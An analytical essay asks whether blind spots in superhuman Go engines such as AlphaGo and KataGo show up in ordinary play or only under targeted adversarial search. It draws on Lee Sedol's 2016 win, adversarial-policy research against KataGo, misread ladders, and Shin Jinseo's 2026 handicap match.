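# Whether blind spots of superhuman systems surface without an adversary searching for them

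## What is a blind spot, and what counts as a search for one?

Go programs have played better than any human since about 2016. In March of that year, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Later programs are even stronger, but they still misjudge some positions badly. Those misjudgements might surface in ordinary games, or they might stay hidden until somebody searches for them.

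There is evidence that ordinary play can expose a system's blind spots, and also that it can miss serious ones for years. AlphaGo lost one game of its match against Lee Sedol, who was simply trying to win. KataGo is a stronger Go program, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat it. That program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even though it lost to human amateurs. Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw before. Whether strong opponents will usually run into such flaws in the course of play depends on which of these cases is more typical.

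### The game

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Black goes first, and a stone stays where it is unless the opponent captures it. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. The player who occupies and surrounds more of the board at the end wins. White gets extra points, usually between five and eight, to compensate for moving second. These points are called komi. When the players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and starts with extra stones, called handicap stones, already on the board.

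An eye is an empty space that a group encloses. A group with two separate eyes is alive, because the opponent would have to fill both at once to capture it and can place only one stone at a time. A group that can neither make two eyes nor escape is usually dead, even while its stones are still on the board. Much of the hard calculation in Go is about which groups live. When two groups have each other trapped, the one with more liberties generally captures the other first.

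Three patterns matter later. In a ladder, the defender has only one move that escapes capture, and the attacker has only one that renews the threat. The chase runs diagonally across the board, often for dozens of moves, and its result depends on stones at the far side. A ko is a shape that would let the players take and retake one stone for ever. The rules forbid immediate recapture, so a player who wants the stone back must first move elsewhere, preferably making a threat the opponent has to answer. A cyclic group is a connected group that forms a closed loop around other stones.

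### How an engine chooses a move

Modern engines combine two neural networks with a look-ahead procedure called tree search. The policy network gives each possible move in a position a probability of being a good one. The value network estimates who will win from a position. The search starts from the current position, follows a promising move, then a promising reply, and continues until it reaches a position it has not examined. The value network scores that position, and the search adds the score to the running average of every move along the path. The number of positions the engine examines before it moves is called its visits.

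The rule for picking which move to follow explains a good deal about what search can and cannot repair. KataGo's creator, Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives it as follows. At each position the search takes the move *c* with the highest value of

V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c))

Here V(c) is the average estimate for the positions examined beyond move c, P(c) is the policy network's probability for that move, N(c) is the number of times the search has visited it, and N is the total number of visits to all available moves. The right-hand term is a bonus for moves with a high policy probability and few visits.

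Suppose the policy network gives the right move a probability of 1 in 10,000. After 1,600 visits, the move's bonus is 0.0044. With Wu's settings, an untried move also starts with an estimated value up to 0.2 below the average for the position it is played from. If the estimates for the other moves don't change, the search needs about 3.3 million total visits before it first tries the right move. The search is even less likely to try such a move deeper in the tree, where each position gets a small share of the visits.

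Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays at about the level of a top-100 European player without search, and well above the best humans with 4,096 visits. With ten million visits, KataGo takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

The networks learn through self-play, in which the engine plays many games against itself. The policy network learns to reproduce the moves that tree search chose, and the value network learns to predict who won. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes a feedback loop in which better networks make the search stronger and a stronger search gives the networks better targets. AlphaGo first learned to imitate strong amateurs' games from internet servers, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. KataGo, by contrast, began from random moves.

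### What counts as a blind spot

An otherwise very strong system has a blind spot when it systematically misjudges one kind of situation and its normal amount of search does not correct the error. Many engine errors are not blind spots. For example, a move that gives away a point in a won game is an inaccuracy. Wang and colleagues note that the best engines are still some way from perfect play and make mistakes fairly often, some of them substantial, and that a stronger engine may be enough to fix many of these.

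It can be hard to tell whether an error is systematic. In *KataGo Ladder Blindness*, a forum user, sunshower, posted a position from a game between KataGo and another engine, Leela Zero. KataGo's preferred move there was a losing one that relied on a ladder that did not work, and its preference did not change after more than 500,000 playouts (simulated lines of play, roughly the same as visits). An older KataGo network read the same ladder correctly. Wu replied that this was "not exactly a blind spot, just some misreading" of a deep tactic. That seems right on the definition used here, because one misread position is not yet a kind of situation, although the error persisted through far more search than most users would ever run. The trouble with ladders in general was systematic. Many engines misjudged them, even with thousands of playouts per move, until Wu gave KataGo a hand-written ladder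 module.

Some positions are hard for everyone. People have spent person-years studying Problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713, without finding a certain solution. *Updates and a New Run*, a blog post from Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu developed KataGo, reports that every earlier engine failed almost completely on the problem. That failure alone would be little evidence of a blind spot, since humans have not settled the problem either. But the post attributes it partly to unusual shapes and very large fights, which engines also mishandle in ordinary games and where humans sometimes do better. After a week of training in which about 70% of the games started from the problem, KataGo handled it well and proposed new moves. Hard positions and blind spots therefore can't be cleanly separated. The best practical sign of a blind spot is that a much weaker player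 gets the position right.

A "normal amount of search" also has to be specified as a number of visits. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win against their adversary. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. In five other positions, from games it had lost while using a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion, around a hundred times what engine tournaments typically use. At 1,600 visits, KataGo would make an error in all fifteen. A blind spot must therefore be defined relative to an amount of search, since enough extra search removes some blind spots.

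### Five levels of search pressure

The ways people can come across a blind spot take very different amounts of effort, and it helps to rank them by how much pressure they put on the engine.

1. Sampling of typical positions. A tester collects positions without aiming at any weakness and checks the engine's answers. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) works in roughly this way, with endgame positions for which exact calculation can establish the best move.
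2. Ordinary use. Hobbyists review their games, professionals prepare openings, and engines play one another. The positions are whatever happens to come up.
3. An opponent trying to win. The opponent steers the game, but towards victory and not towards a flaw.
4. A person probing for weaknesses. Somebody tries odd positions or odd strategies to see what the engine gets wrong.
5. An automated search with access to the system. A program tries huge numbers of positions against a copy of the engine and learns from the results. The adversary that beat KataGo is of this type, an adversarial policy: a player trained only to beat one fixed opponent. It could query KataGo's network on any position, though it could not see the network's internal weights.

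"Ordinary play" here means ordinary use and opponents who are trying to win. "Targeted search" means probing, by a person or a program.

In a two-player game, ordinary play is hard to separate from a search for blind spots, because every opponent tries to make the engine go wrong. Wang and colleagues call Go "naturally an adversarial setting" and for that reason expected an engine's average performance to be a decent guide to its worst. Opponents differ in how much they know about the particular engine and how many attempts they get. Lee had five games, while the adversarial policy trained for hundreds of millions of steps.

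The moves in a game do little to show whether a player was searching for a blind spot. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game series against KataGo after losing the opening game. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the second game, Shin had two handicap stones, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had 20 seconds a move. Shin played Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger, an enormous opening sequence that uses up much of the board. This left KataGo less room to catch up, so it was a sound way to protect a lead. The Flying Dagger is also on Wang and colleagues' list of known engine weaknesses, though Wu patched it in KataGo by adding a large collection of variations to its training. A player who chose it because engines used to get it wrong would be probing, but would play the same moves as one who chose it to protect a lead.

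In *Code Name*, a 2026 forum thread about handicap matches between professionals and engines, one player suggests that humans could win by exploiting blind spots, or "novel trivial weaknesses of the neural net".

A better test than intention is whether the winning strategy works against other opponents. Wang and colleagues look for what they call non-transitivity, where the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and human amateurs beat the adversary. Such a strategy wins by exploiting something peculiar to the engine. By contrast, Shin's careful defence of a 17-point lead would presumably work against most opponents.

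Putting more pressure on a system does not always expose more of its errors. According to the newspaper, strong humans avoid fights with an engine because they assume it has already calculated the outcome of any fight it starts. A professional with a lead may therefore stay away from the complicated positions where an engine is most likely to blunder. Careless amateurs could be better at exposing errors of that sort.

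### Three conditions for surfacing

A blind spot surfaces when a situation that triggers it arises, the error changes the outcome, and someone notices. The chance of this in any one game is the product of the three events' probabilities, each conditional on the earlier events. As a hypothetical example, if the situation arises in one game in 1,000, the error decides a quarter of those games, and someone spots the cause in half of those, the flaw surfaces once in 8,000 games on average. Automated search raises all three probabilities because it is designed to produce the situation, keeps only the versions that win, and counts its wins.

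Some errors never surface because the situations that trigger them never occur. Wang and colleagues show a hand-built position in which Black has a row of disconnected groups and a large White group to capture. Black wins by connecting any two groups that White plays between, or any other two if White plays elsewhere. A human can easily follow this rule, but KataGo, playing both sides, loses as Black 40% of the time. The position looks quite unlike anything in a real game, so an engine could have this weakness and never lose a real game because of it.

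An error can also occur without changing the result. Wang and colleagues examined 50 games between their adversary and KataGo at a million visits. KataGo won nine. In five of those nine, the adversary had trapped a cyclic group and reached a winning position, but then blundered and let the group escape. KataGo had made the error in all five games, but anyone who judged it by results would have counted them as evidence of its strength. A flaw can stay hidden this way for years. KataGo also tends to end the game too early under computer scoring rules, which makes no difference under the rules humans use, and Gleave and colleagues suggest that this may be why the flaw survived so long.

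Finally, an error can decide a game without either player noticing it. The 2021 forum thread *a rare katago l&d issue* ("l&d" stands for "life and death") concerns a game that KataGo played against itself. White blundered on move 172. Black could have killed a large White group in reply, but missed the chance and resigned shortly afterwards. Both sides relied on the same judgement, so neither could exploit the other's mistake, and a KataGo network that analysed the position afterwards still estimated that White was ahead by 30 to 50 points. A British amateur found the error by accident, having looked at the game only because the resignation made no sense to him. The network's estimate reversed once he had played the winning line out to the end. Wu replied in the thread that search has a "surprisingly limited" ability to correct a network's raw judgement when it is wrong, and offered to add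 positions from the game to KataGo's training.

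## Was AlphaGo's 2016 collapse a failure in ordinary play?

AlphaGo lost to Lee Sedol in the fourth game of their match in Seoul, on 13 March 2016. It had won the first three games, but the match was set to run for all five. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), a match diary by the head of DeepMind, lists the conditions: no handicap, komi of 7.5 points, two hours per side plus three one-minute overtime periods, and a million-dollar prize for the winner of the match.

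### Moves 78 to 87

Lee had White in game 4. He took secure territory early and let AlphaGo build a large area of influence in the centre, which he then had to break into. On move 78 he played a wedge, placing a stone between two black stones, at L11. AlphaGo replied at K10. White's stones in the centre broke out, AlphaGo's play deteriorated, and it resigned after 180 moves.

During the game, Hassabis wrote on Twitter that move 79 was the mistake and that AlphaGo had realised this only at about move 87. WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reports that he then explained "realisation" as the output of the value network, which had been around 70% at move 79 and "dived" at move 87. AlphaGo therefore chose four moves (79, 81, 83 and 85) while its estimated chance of winning was far too high.

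Lee Sedol's wedge in game 4 probably should not have worked, though many commentators called it brilliant. In the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, apetresc (2016) asked what White could do if Black replied at L10, directly below the wedge, which leaves the new stone with a single liberty. Kim Myungwan, a professional of the highest rank who was commentating on the game, found nothing good for White after that reply. Solomon, another user in the thread, collected the views of other professionals. Cho Hyeyeon also thought the wedge failed, and Zhang Dongyue could not find a way to save it. Gu Li reportedly called the move divine, but the part of Gu's commentary that Solomon found did not cover L10. However, one analysis quoted in the thread concluded that White could gain enough at the top and on the right after L10 to keep the game close.

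Michael Redmond, a Go professional who commentated for DeepMind, went through the game again and by the next day was convinced that the wedge did not work. Garlock (2016), in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, adds that senior members of the DeepMind team reviewed the key points with Redmond after the game and again at breakfast. The team was still trying to understand AlphaGo's mistake.

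If Lee's wedge was sound, AlphaGo must have gone wrong earlier, by allowing it. But the professional analysis favours the view that L10 refutes the wedge, in which case AlphaGo was right to rate its position highly until Lee played, and the failure began with its reply. The analysis also suggests that people much weaker than AlphaGo could get the position right, as one would expect with a blind spot. A British amateur in the thread wrote that L10 was the second reply that came to mind. The position was not easy, though. An Younggil, a professional who later published analysis of the best line for Black, admitted missing L10 while watching.

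In a blog post after the match, Google put the chance of anyone playing move 78 at 1 in 10,000. The figure probably comes from the policy network, which had learned to predict human moves. If so, AlphaGo had probably examined few lines that included the move before Lee Sedol played it. But Google gave the same figure for AlphaGo's own move 37 in game 2, which helped it win, so its search could still find a move with such a low probability.

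The low probability also does not explain why AlphaGo answered the wedge badly, because by then it could search from the new position. It spent its usual minute or so on move 79, according to a chart of thinking times that a user linked in the same thread. The user doubted that more time would have helped, since AlphaGo's estimate did not fall until eight moves later. The search could have found the refutation, but nothing in the value network's output indicated that the obvious reply was bad.

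All this concerns one position, but a blind spot has to cover a type of situation. Lee thought the problem was more general. In 2019 he attributed his win to a bug in AlphaGo (CNN, 2019). Neowin's *One of the biggest Go players retires* quotes him as adding that "such a bug still occurs" in Fine Art, a Chinese engine that rarely lost to humans even when it gave them two handicap stones. He said that when it did lose, it lost "in a strange way". This is one expert's impression, whereas the AlphaGo team had counted how often its own program went wrong.

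### A known rate and unknown places

About four years after the match, AlphaGo's lead researcher, David Silver, discussed the team's predictions in the *David Silver* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. Before the match, each team member held out fingers to show how many games they expected AlphaGo to win. The guesses varied widely. Silver held out four, and says he based his prediction "purely on data". The team had established that in around one game in five AlphaGo developed what they called a delusion, a hole in its knowledge that left it unable to understand the position fully for tens of moves. AlphaGo seemed to play far beyond any human except when it had a delusion, when Silver says the opposite was true.

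Silver counts AlphaGo's misjudgment in game 4 as a delusion. By Hassabis's figures, the value network's error lasted only about eight moves, a short time for a delusion. Lee exploited the mistake at once, which gave the value network clearer positions to judge. A delusion that nobody exploited could easily last longer.

A simple model shows what the team could expect. Suppose that each game independently has a 20% chance of a delusion, that every delusion loses the game, and that AlphaGo wins all its other games. The expected number of losses in five games is 5 × 0.2 = 1. The chance of at least one loss is

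1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

A 4–1 win is the most likely result, at 41%. A 5–0 win has a 33% chance, and two or more losses have a 26% chance, including about a 6% chance that AlphaGo loses the match. On these numbers, DeepMind should have been more surprised by a 5–0 win than by a 4–1 win, and AlphaGo could lose a game without Lee doing anything unusual.

The result is much weaker as evidence for the one-in-five figure. One loss in five games is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any loss rate between about 0.5% and 72%. The support for the figure comes from the team's earlier measurements, and the match is only consistent with them. The figure is also approximate. The chance of at least one loss in five games would be 41% at a true rate of 10% and 83% at a true rate of 30%.

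Silver's 2016 account of what the team knew about AlphaGo's weaknesses sounded quite different. According to beSUCCESS, he said after game 4 that it was hard to know "when and where" holes in its knowledge would occur, and that "it's hard to find weaknesses from internal evaluations alone". If the team had already measured delusions in a fifth of games, it had evidently found a weakness through internal evaluation.

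The two statements are consistent if the team knew how often AlphaGo badly misjudged a position but not which positions it would misjudge. The rate can be estimated by playing many games and counting those in which AlphaGo's judgement turns out to be badly wrong. Fixing the problem, or warning of it during a game, requires knowing which positions cause it, and these can't be identified from a list of past failures unless they have something recognisable in common. The team could therefore predict that AlphaGo would probably lose a game to Lee and still be unable to explain the loss the next morning.

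The rate may also have been wrong for Lee. If the team estimated it from games between versions of AlphaGo, it would leave out misjudgements that both sides shared and neither exploited, and Lee might find some of those. He might also miss a delusion that another program would have exploited, or keep the game simple enough that fewer delusions arose. The model excludes these possibilities because it assumes that a delusion always loses the game and that delusions are equally frequent against every opponent.

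Its other weak point is the assumption that the games were independent. Lee learned between games. According to Hassabis's diary, Song Taegon, a Korean professional, said after game 4 that Lee could now read AlphaGo better. If so, AlphaGo was more likely to lose game 4 than game 1, and 20% would at best be an average. Such learning could matter a great deal over a longer match. One user in the forum thread thought that AlphaGo would probably repeat its moves, including the mistake, if Lee played the same game again as White. If that is right, a player could reliably reproduce an otherwise rare failure.

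### Sixty wins in a row

AlphaGo's next version, playing as Master, had a much longer run against humans, which Silver says it won 60 games to nil. Its opponents included Xie Erhao, a young Chinese professional whose game Redmond reviewed for the American Go E-Journal's *AGA Master Review Series* (2017).

If Master had lost each game with a probability of 20%, its chance of winning 60 in a row would have been 0.8⁶⁰, or about 1 in 650,000. So it clearly did better against these opponents than the older program's rate of delusions would imply. To find an upper limit on its loss rate, one can ask what rate *p* would make 60 straight wins only 5% likely:

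(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.049

Master won 60 games in a row, which puts its loss rate below about 5% with 95% confidence. But a program that lost an average of ten games in every 1,000 would still win 60 in a row 55% of the time.

The calculation also treats the 60 games as independent samples from one kind of play, so it doesn't apply to an opponent who studied Master for weeks and could try the same idea repeatedly. And it limits only the rate of losses, which may be lower than the rate of delusions. Silver believed that further self-play would let a program correct its delusions. The 60 wins are consistent with that, but also with delusions that had only become rarer or harder for humans to reach.

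### Was Lee looking for a flaw?

There is good evidence that Lee did some probing during the match. Redmond said Lee had arguably departed from his true style in the first two games to try to find a weakness. Yoo Changhyuk, a Korean professional, said Lee made difficult moves in game 1 to unsettle AlphaGo, then tried playing safe in game 2. Both comments appear in Hassabis's diary.

The most obvious test came in game 3, when Lee was losing and started a fight that led to a double ko, with two kos in play at once. Silver says in the interview that no Go program had ever handled double kos correctly, and that Lee knew this. AlphaGo handled it perfectly. Lee Hyunwook, another Korean commentator, thought Lee Sedol had made some of his late moves to understand AlphaGo better. After game 4, Lee Sedol himself said he had found weaknesses in the program (Janjevic, 2016, *Lee scores first victory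 against AlphaGo*).

DeepMind was looking for flaws too. In *Q&As 'I'll never exchange this win for anything in the world'*, the reporters Lee and Park (2017) quote Hassabis as saying that the team had come to Seoul to find AlphaGo's weaknesses. Silver said at the same press conference that one of the main reasons for the match was to have a very strong player expose its holes. If "ordinary play" requires that nobody involved wants to find a flaw, the match does not qualify.

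But DeepMind did not choose Lee's moves, and in game 4 he chose them for ordinary reasons. In remarks translated in the forum thread, he said afterwards that he had searched hard for an alternative to move 78 and found none, and he was puzzled by the praise for it. Solomon at first suspected that the move, a wedge, was a trick play. He then withdrew the suggestion, reasoning that a trick player knowingly chooses an inferior move, while the wedge was the best move available.

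Lee's wider strategy was also normal. Redmond compared it to the style of Honinbo Shuwa, a 19th-century Japanese master who beat opponents by taking territory early and then invading the area they had built up. Lee had been trying this against AlphaGo since game 2 without success. Redmond also expected the wedge to surprise most players, so Lee's winning idea did not depend on a weakness peculiar to AlphaGo, even if AlphaGo's collapse afterwards was unusual.

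Lee did not prepare like someone hunting for a flaw, either. In *8 years later*, he recalls expecting "an easy victory" and "a casual experiment". In August 2026, he told the Korean reporter 연 that he had known too little about AI and prepared too little, and that more preparation might have changed a lot (연, 2026, *나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람...당황할 필요없다*).

The players would normally have drawn for colours in game 5, but Lee asked for Black. *Game 5*, DeepMind's official commentary (Fan, Gu and Zhou, 2016), explains that he had already won as White and wanted to prove that he could win with Black. Someone who aimed to exploit a flaw would have asked for White and tried to reach the same kind of position. Lee did keep his general approach from game 4 by taking territory early, and he played the first 16 moves so fast that he seemed to have prepared them.

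On balance, game 4 was a failure in ordinary play. It belongs at the third level of search pressure, where an opponent is trying to win, though Lee did some probing in the earlier games. The probes that commentators identified all failed, and AlphaGo broke down when Lee played the only move he thought gave him a chance. The team's figure also supports this classification, since AlphaGo had been developing delusions before Lee played it. The probing may still have helped, because the first three games taught Lee something about how AlphaGo played, and nobody knows whether he would have won without them.

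The case is also a limited guide to ordinary use. Lee was one of the strongest players in the world, and Silver thought it took a player that strong to push AlphaGo into a blind spot. A weaker opponent might never have reached a position where the wedge was possible, or might not have known how to continue after AlphaGo's mistake.

### The false alarm in game 5

Lee's win was easy to notice because AlphaGo resigned in front of a huge audience. Two days later, AlphaGo's team watched the next game and mistakenly thought the system was having a delusion.

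AlphaGo, now playing White, made several moves that looked wrong. Redmond thought that move 48 resembled the mistake in game 4. At move 58, AlphaGo made an exchange that killed its own group on the left, where many live commentators had already seen how White could exploit a weakness in Black's position. Silver says the team was convinced that AlphaGo was badly misjudging the position. AlphaGo estimated throughout that it was winning, and the team saw that the estimate was right only in the last few moves. Lee resigned after 280 moves.

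Fan Hui, the professional who wrote the commentary, went through AlphaGo's data afterwards. Its estimated chance of winning rose from 56% at move 26 to more than 70% by move 68, 84% at move 90 and 92% at move 144. Fan agreed that move 58 was foolish if one was looking for the best move, and that AlphaGo might have missed a chance to settle the game. The observers had spotted a real mistake but overestimated the harm it did. White was not behind, and the dead stones later helped it gain territory at the bottom.

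Fan concluded that AlphaGo "was not confused the way it had been in game 4", and noted that its win rate had barely changed around move 58. But a steady win rate is poor evidence of this, because AlphaGo's estimate also stayed high during its delusion in game 4. At move 79 of that game, when AlphaGo made its mistake, the value network gave it about a 70% chance of winning and was badly wrong. At move 68 of game 5, AlphaGo's estimate was just above 70%, and it went on to win. An observer with only those numbers could not have told the two games apart.

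Strange moves were not a reliable sign either, since move 37 in game 2 had looked strange but was good. To catch a delusion in progress, someone would have had to work out the position independently, as Kim did when he looked at L10. That was possible in game 4 because the question depended on one local fight. In game 5 it depended on the balance of the whole board, which AlphaGo usually judged better than the people checking it.

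Silver concluded from game 5 that people have to trust a system once it can judge better than they can. But anyone applying that rule at move 79 of game 4 would have trusted AlphaGo just after it made its losing mistake.

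## What other engine errors have appeared in ordinary play?

Since AlphaGo's loss to Lee, Go players and developers have found many other engine errors without building an attack, usually because a human reviewing a game had reason to doubt the engine. Some of these errors persisted through hundreds of thousands or even millions of visits, so ordinary play can expose deep misjudgements, though it is hard to say how often it does.

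### Ladders

Misread ladders were the best-known weakness of the early self-play engines. Human beginners learn to read ladders early, but engines of professional strength started ladders that didn't work. These errors are hard to overlook because a misread ladder often ends with one side losing a long string of stones.

A ladder can be too long for tree search to follow to the end, even though it offers few choices at each move. Suppose a ladder takes 50 moves to reach the stone that decides it, and the policy network gives each correct move a probability of 90%. If the search divides its visits roughly in proportion to those probabilities, about 0.5% of them reach that stone (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005), or 8 visits out of 1,600. At 80% per move, the share drops to about one visit in 70,000. Until a visit reaches the stone, the engine depends on the value network's estimate of an unfinished ladder.

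Wu's hand-written ladder module solved the basic problem for KataGo, but not every related one. In the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a user who is apparently Wu explains that smaller KataGo networks can still misjudge moves that break a ladder from a distance, and have trouble when the right plan is to play out a ladder that doesn't work, as Lee Sedol once did. The larger networks handle these cases better, though not perfectly. Another user attributes the improvement to training on broken ladders from professional games, and says this did not make KataGo worse at normal ladders.

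KataGo misread one ladder even after 500,000 playouts. Before reporting the error, sunshower waited about six months to see whether normal training would correct it, but training did not. An older KataGo network had read the same ladder correctly, so a network can evidently get worse at a particular position while getting stronger overall.

### Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger

The Flying Dagger caused more trouble for people who used KataGo to review their games. The user who is apparently Wu calls it the most notable of several corner openings that the small networks could judge very badly. People play these openings, so a reviewer could run into the problem without trying anything odd. He does not say how many visits the small networks would need to judge the Flying Dagger correctly. A single number would probably not be enough, because the opening has many variations and an engine can go wrong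 at different points in each.

To fix this, Wu made KataGo play from positions that it rarely reached by itself. According to the release notes for KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets*, between 5% and 10% of the training drew on human games and other outside material. Some of this material supplied starting positions for self-play, and some supplied "hints", which are good moves that the engine would not expect and that training forces it to search more deeply. KataGo still played the games itself, so it learned from its own results rather than simply copying human moves. According to the notes, the new networks hopefully understand the Flying Dagger significantly better, but their understanding may still be imperfect.

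The new networks were not clearly stronger than earlier versions in games against them, and some may have been slightly weaker, possibly because they had to learn shapes that seldom arise in self-play. Developers usually measure an engine's progress by such games, so a successful repair can look like a step backwards. Something similar happened years later with FD3, a network that a group of competitive users had trained privately. KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes it as perhaps slightly stronger than the official networks in normal games as of April 2025, but possibly behind on fixes for blind spots.

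### The cut at K14 and the missed kill

In a game between the Japanese professionals Ueno Asami and Fujisawa Rina, Ueno, playing Black, cut at K14 on move 159. Whether the cut was good depended on a White group around M10. Several engines, including KataGo and the Chinese program Golaxy, rated that group as alive and would have left it undefended. With few playouts, they rated the cut as a blunder. They needed more than 10,000 playouts to rate it as a very good move, and millions to detect that the group was in trouble. The person who posted the position online thought most human players could judge it.

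At a visit count between those two figures, such as 50,000, an engine would recommend the right move but still be wrong about the group. A user who checked only the recommendation would conclude that search had solved the problem.

The K14 cut looks more like a blind spot than sunshower's ladder does, because weaker players could get it right and several engines got it wrong. It also fits the weakness in large fights that Jane Street had described in 2019.

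The kill that KataGo missed in its game against itself was a harder problem. The British amateur who found it needed about an hour to work out how White could survive in the final position, and he guessed that the problem was professional level. Many strong humans might therefore also have missed it. The amateur did not measure how many visits KataGo needed to find the kill.

He also recalled an older error involving a seki, a standoff in which neither side can capture the other without losing its own stones. The position had defeated even Lee Changho, one of the strongest players in history. KataGo used to treat the group as dead until the neutral points around it were filled, but began to judge it correctly around January 2021. For the other two positions, people offered to add material to KataGo's training, but apparently nobody has published a later test showing that either offer led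 to a fix.

### Collecting errors from professional games

In *KataGo 1.9.0 released!* (2021), Wu, posting as lightvector, asked players to send him records of openings they knew KataGo misjudged. About once a month, he had KataGo start games from positions in such records and play them out. A participant in the rank-inflation thread says most of the positions came from professional games in which the human had found a better move than KataGo's analysis did.

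A change in the engine's evaluation helps confirm an error. Suppose a professional plays a move to which KataGo's policy network gives almost no probability. KataGo has probably not examined the move, so its first analysis is weak evidence about whether the move is good. If its estimate improves sharply for that player once the move is on the board, KataGo has overlooked something. Training games from the position then test the move repeatedly. If the move keeps working, the policy network learns to propose it. If the professional was wrong, the games should show that too.

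Wu warned that the move KataGo overlooks is sometimes not the real blind spot, or not the only one. KataGo may reject a good move because it misses a follow-up several moves later. Someone then has to step through the variation to find the deeper error and the position that needs training.

The routine had no fixed standard for what counted as a blind spot. When a user asked how many playouts to allow before calling something a blind spot, Wu told him to use whatever seemed reasonable for his hardware. Version 1.9.1 made KataGo's analysis mode look at a wider range of moves by default, which helped it find some of the moves it had been missing on its own. Wu still wanted the positions where this happened, because they showed that KataGo had too little experience of an opening.

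Engine errors have also surfaced outside professional games. KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net*, a network for the 9-by-9 board, learned partly from blind spots that people had identified by hand, and partly from amateur games, games between top engines and match games that KataGo had won or lost. On the 7-by-7 board, the commentary to KataGo's opening book describes a variation that the engine misjudges in live analysis. The program that builds the book found and corrected this error and several others through very long search.

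This work falls between observation and targeted search. The positions come from ordinary play, because the professionals were trying to beat each other and did not steer towards KataGo's weaknesses. But somebody then searches the games for the engine's errors, as a person probing for weaknesses would. This makes errors much easier to notice, and KataGo no longer has to lose a game because of an error before anyone finds it. The relevant situation must still have come up in somebody's game, which is why a collection of professional games could contain thousands of difficult openings and hardly any cyclic groups.

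It also tends to find errors that humans can recognise. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, told Lantz in a 2026 interview for the blog *Donkeyspace* that he believes KataGo misjudges many other patterns. He sees no reason why they should all be easy for humans to understand. Very strong players can presumably recognise more of them. Morse says that Shin Jinseo, in commentaries on his own world championship games, sometimes rejected KataGo's recommendation as an error and gave what he believed was the correct move.

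Humans also raise false alarms, as AlphaGo's team did in game 5. Morse once studied a game KataGo played against itself and thought the engine had missed a clever tactic some 50 moves ahead. The person who ran the game checked the engine's data and saw that KataGo had found the tactic. It had allowed the tactic because doing so was the most complicated way to try to avoid losing by a point.

Wu described the method and gave the proportion of training that used outside material, but did not say how many blind spots he had collected or how many games he had gone through to find them. The collection therefore shows that such errors exist, but not how common they are.

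### Fortresses in chess

Chess engines have a comparable problem with fortresses. A fortress is a position in which one side has more material but cannot break through, so the game should end in a draw. Extra material usually wins, so an engine may keep estimating that the stronger side is well ahead. Searching further may not help much, because the engine has to establish that every plan fails, whereas in a ladder it needs to follow one line to its end. The stronger side can also shuffle its pieces for dozens of moves and reach positions that all look just as promising.

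This error may not show in the result of a tournament game. Suppose an engine has an extra rook and estimates that it is winning, but its opponent has a fortress. The game ends in a draw, as it would have if the engine had understood the position. The misjudgement loses the engine half a point only if it gave up a real winning chance to reach that position. If the defending engine also fails to recognise the fortress, it may avoid a safe draw and lose, which will look like an ordinary defeat.

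Counting surprising draws would therefore not be enough to work out a frequency. A reviewer would have to find games in which an engine's estimate stayed high while nothing changed, then check that the position was a fortress and not a win that both engines had missed. When only a few pieces remain, databases of perfect play can settle the question. *Analysing KataGo* mentions tests of this sort in which some five-piece endgames were far beyond even the best Leela Chess Zero network with deep search, but those tests don't show how often engines fail in tournament games.

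### Shin Jinseo's match against KataGo

Shin started each game well ahead in his July 2026 victory, so the win is not a clear case of an engine failing in ordinary play.

Shin had two handicap stones and KataGo received only half a point of komi, which gave Shin a lead worth about 18.5 points. He also had far more time, with five hours plus overtime of 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and, as 羊城晚报 reports, could not calculate while Shin was thinking. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that the organisers chose these conditions to give both sides roughly equal chances.

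Shin resigned the first game on 17 July after 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*). On its second turn, KataGo made a very unusual approach to a corner. Morse says that Shin took this as a sign that KataGo would play to exploit him rather than simply choose the best moves. Shin became too defensive, felt he had to make up for it, and then started a fight in the centre that he lost.

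Shin planned to keep the next two games simple. The Flying Dagger suited that plan in the second game because he already knew the moves, many of them from studying KataGo. KataGo still attacked in the middle of the game, and Shin said afterwards that at one point he had thought he was going to lose. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) reported that he won by 4.5 points on 19 July. The third game had no fierce middle-game fight, according to 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). Shin won it by 11.5 points after 221 moves. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) gives the final score as 2–1.

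A player who starts with an 18.5-point lead can beat an engine that never makes a mistake, as long as he gives back less than that during the game. Shin gave back 14 points of his lead in the second game and 7 in the third, and both games ended before KataGo caught up. Morse saw no real mistakes by Shin in the third game, only a gradual loss of points that Shin mostly accepted in exchange for a simpler position.

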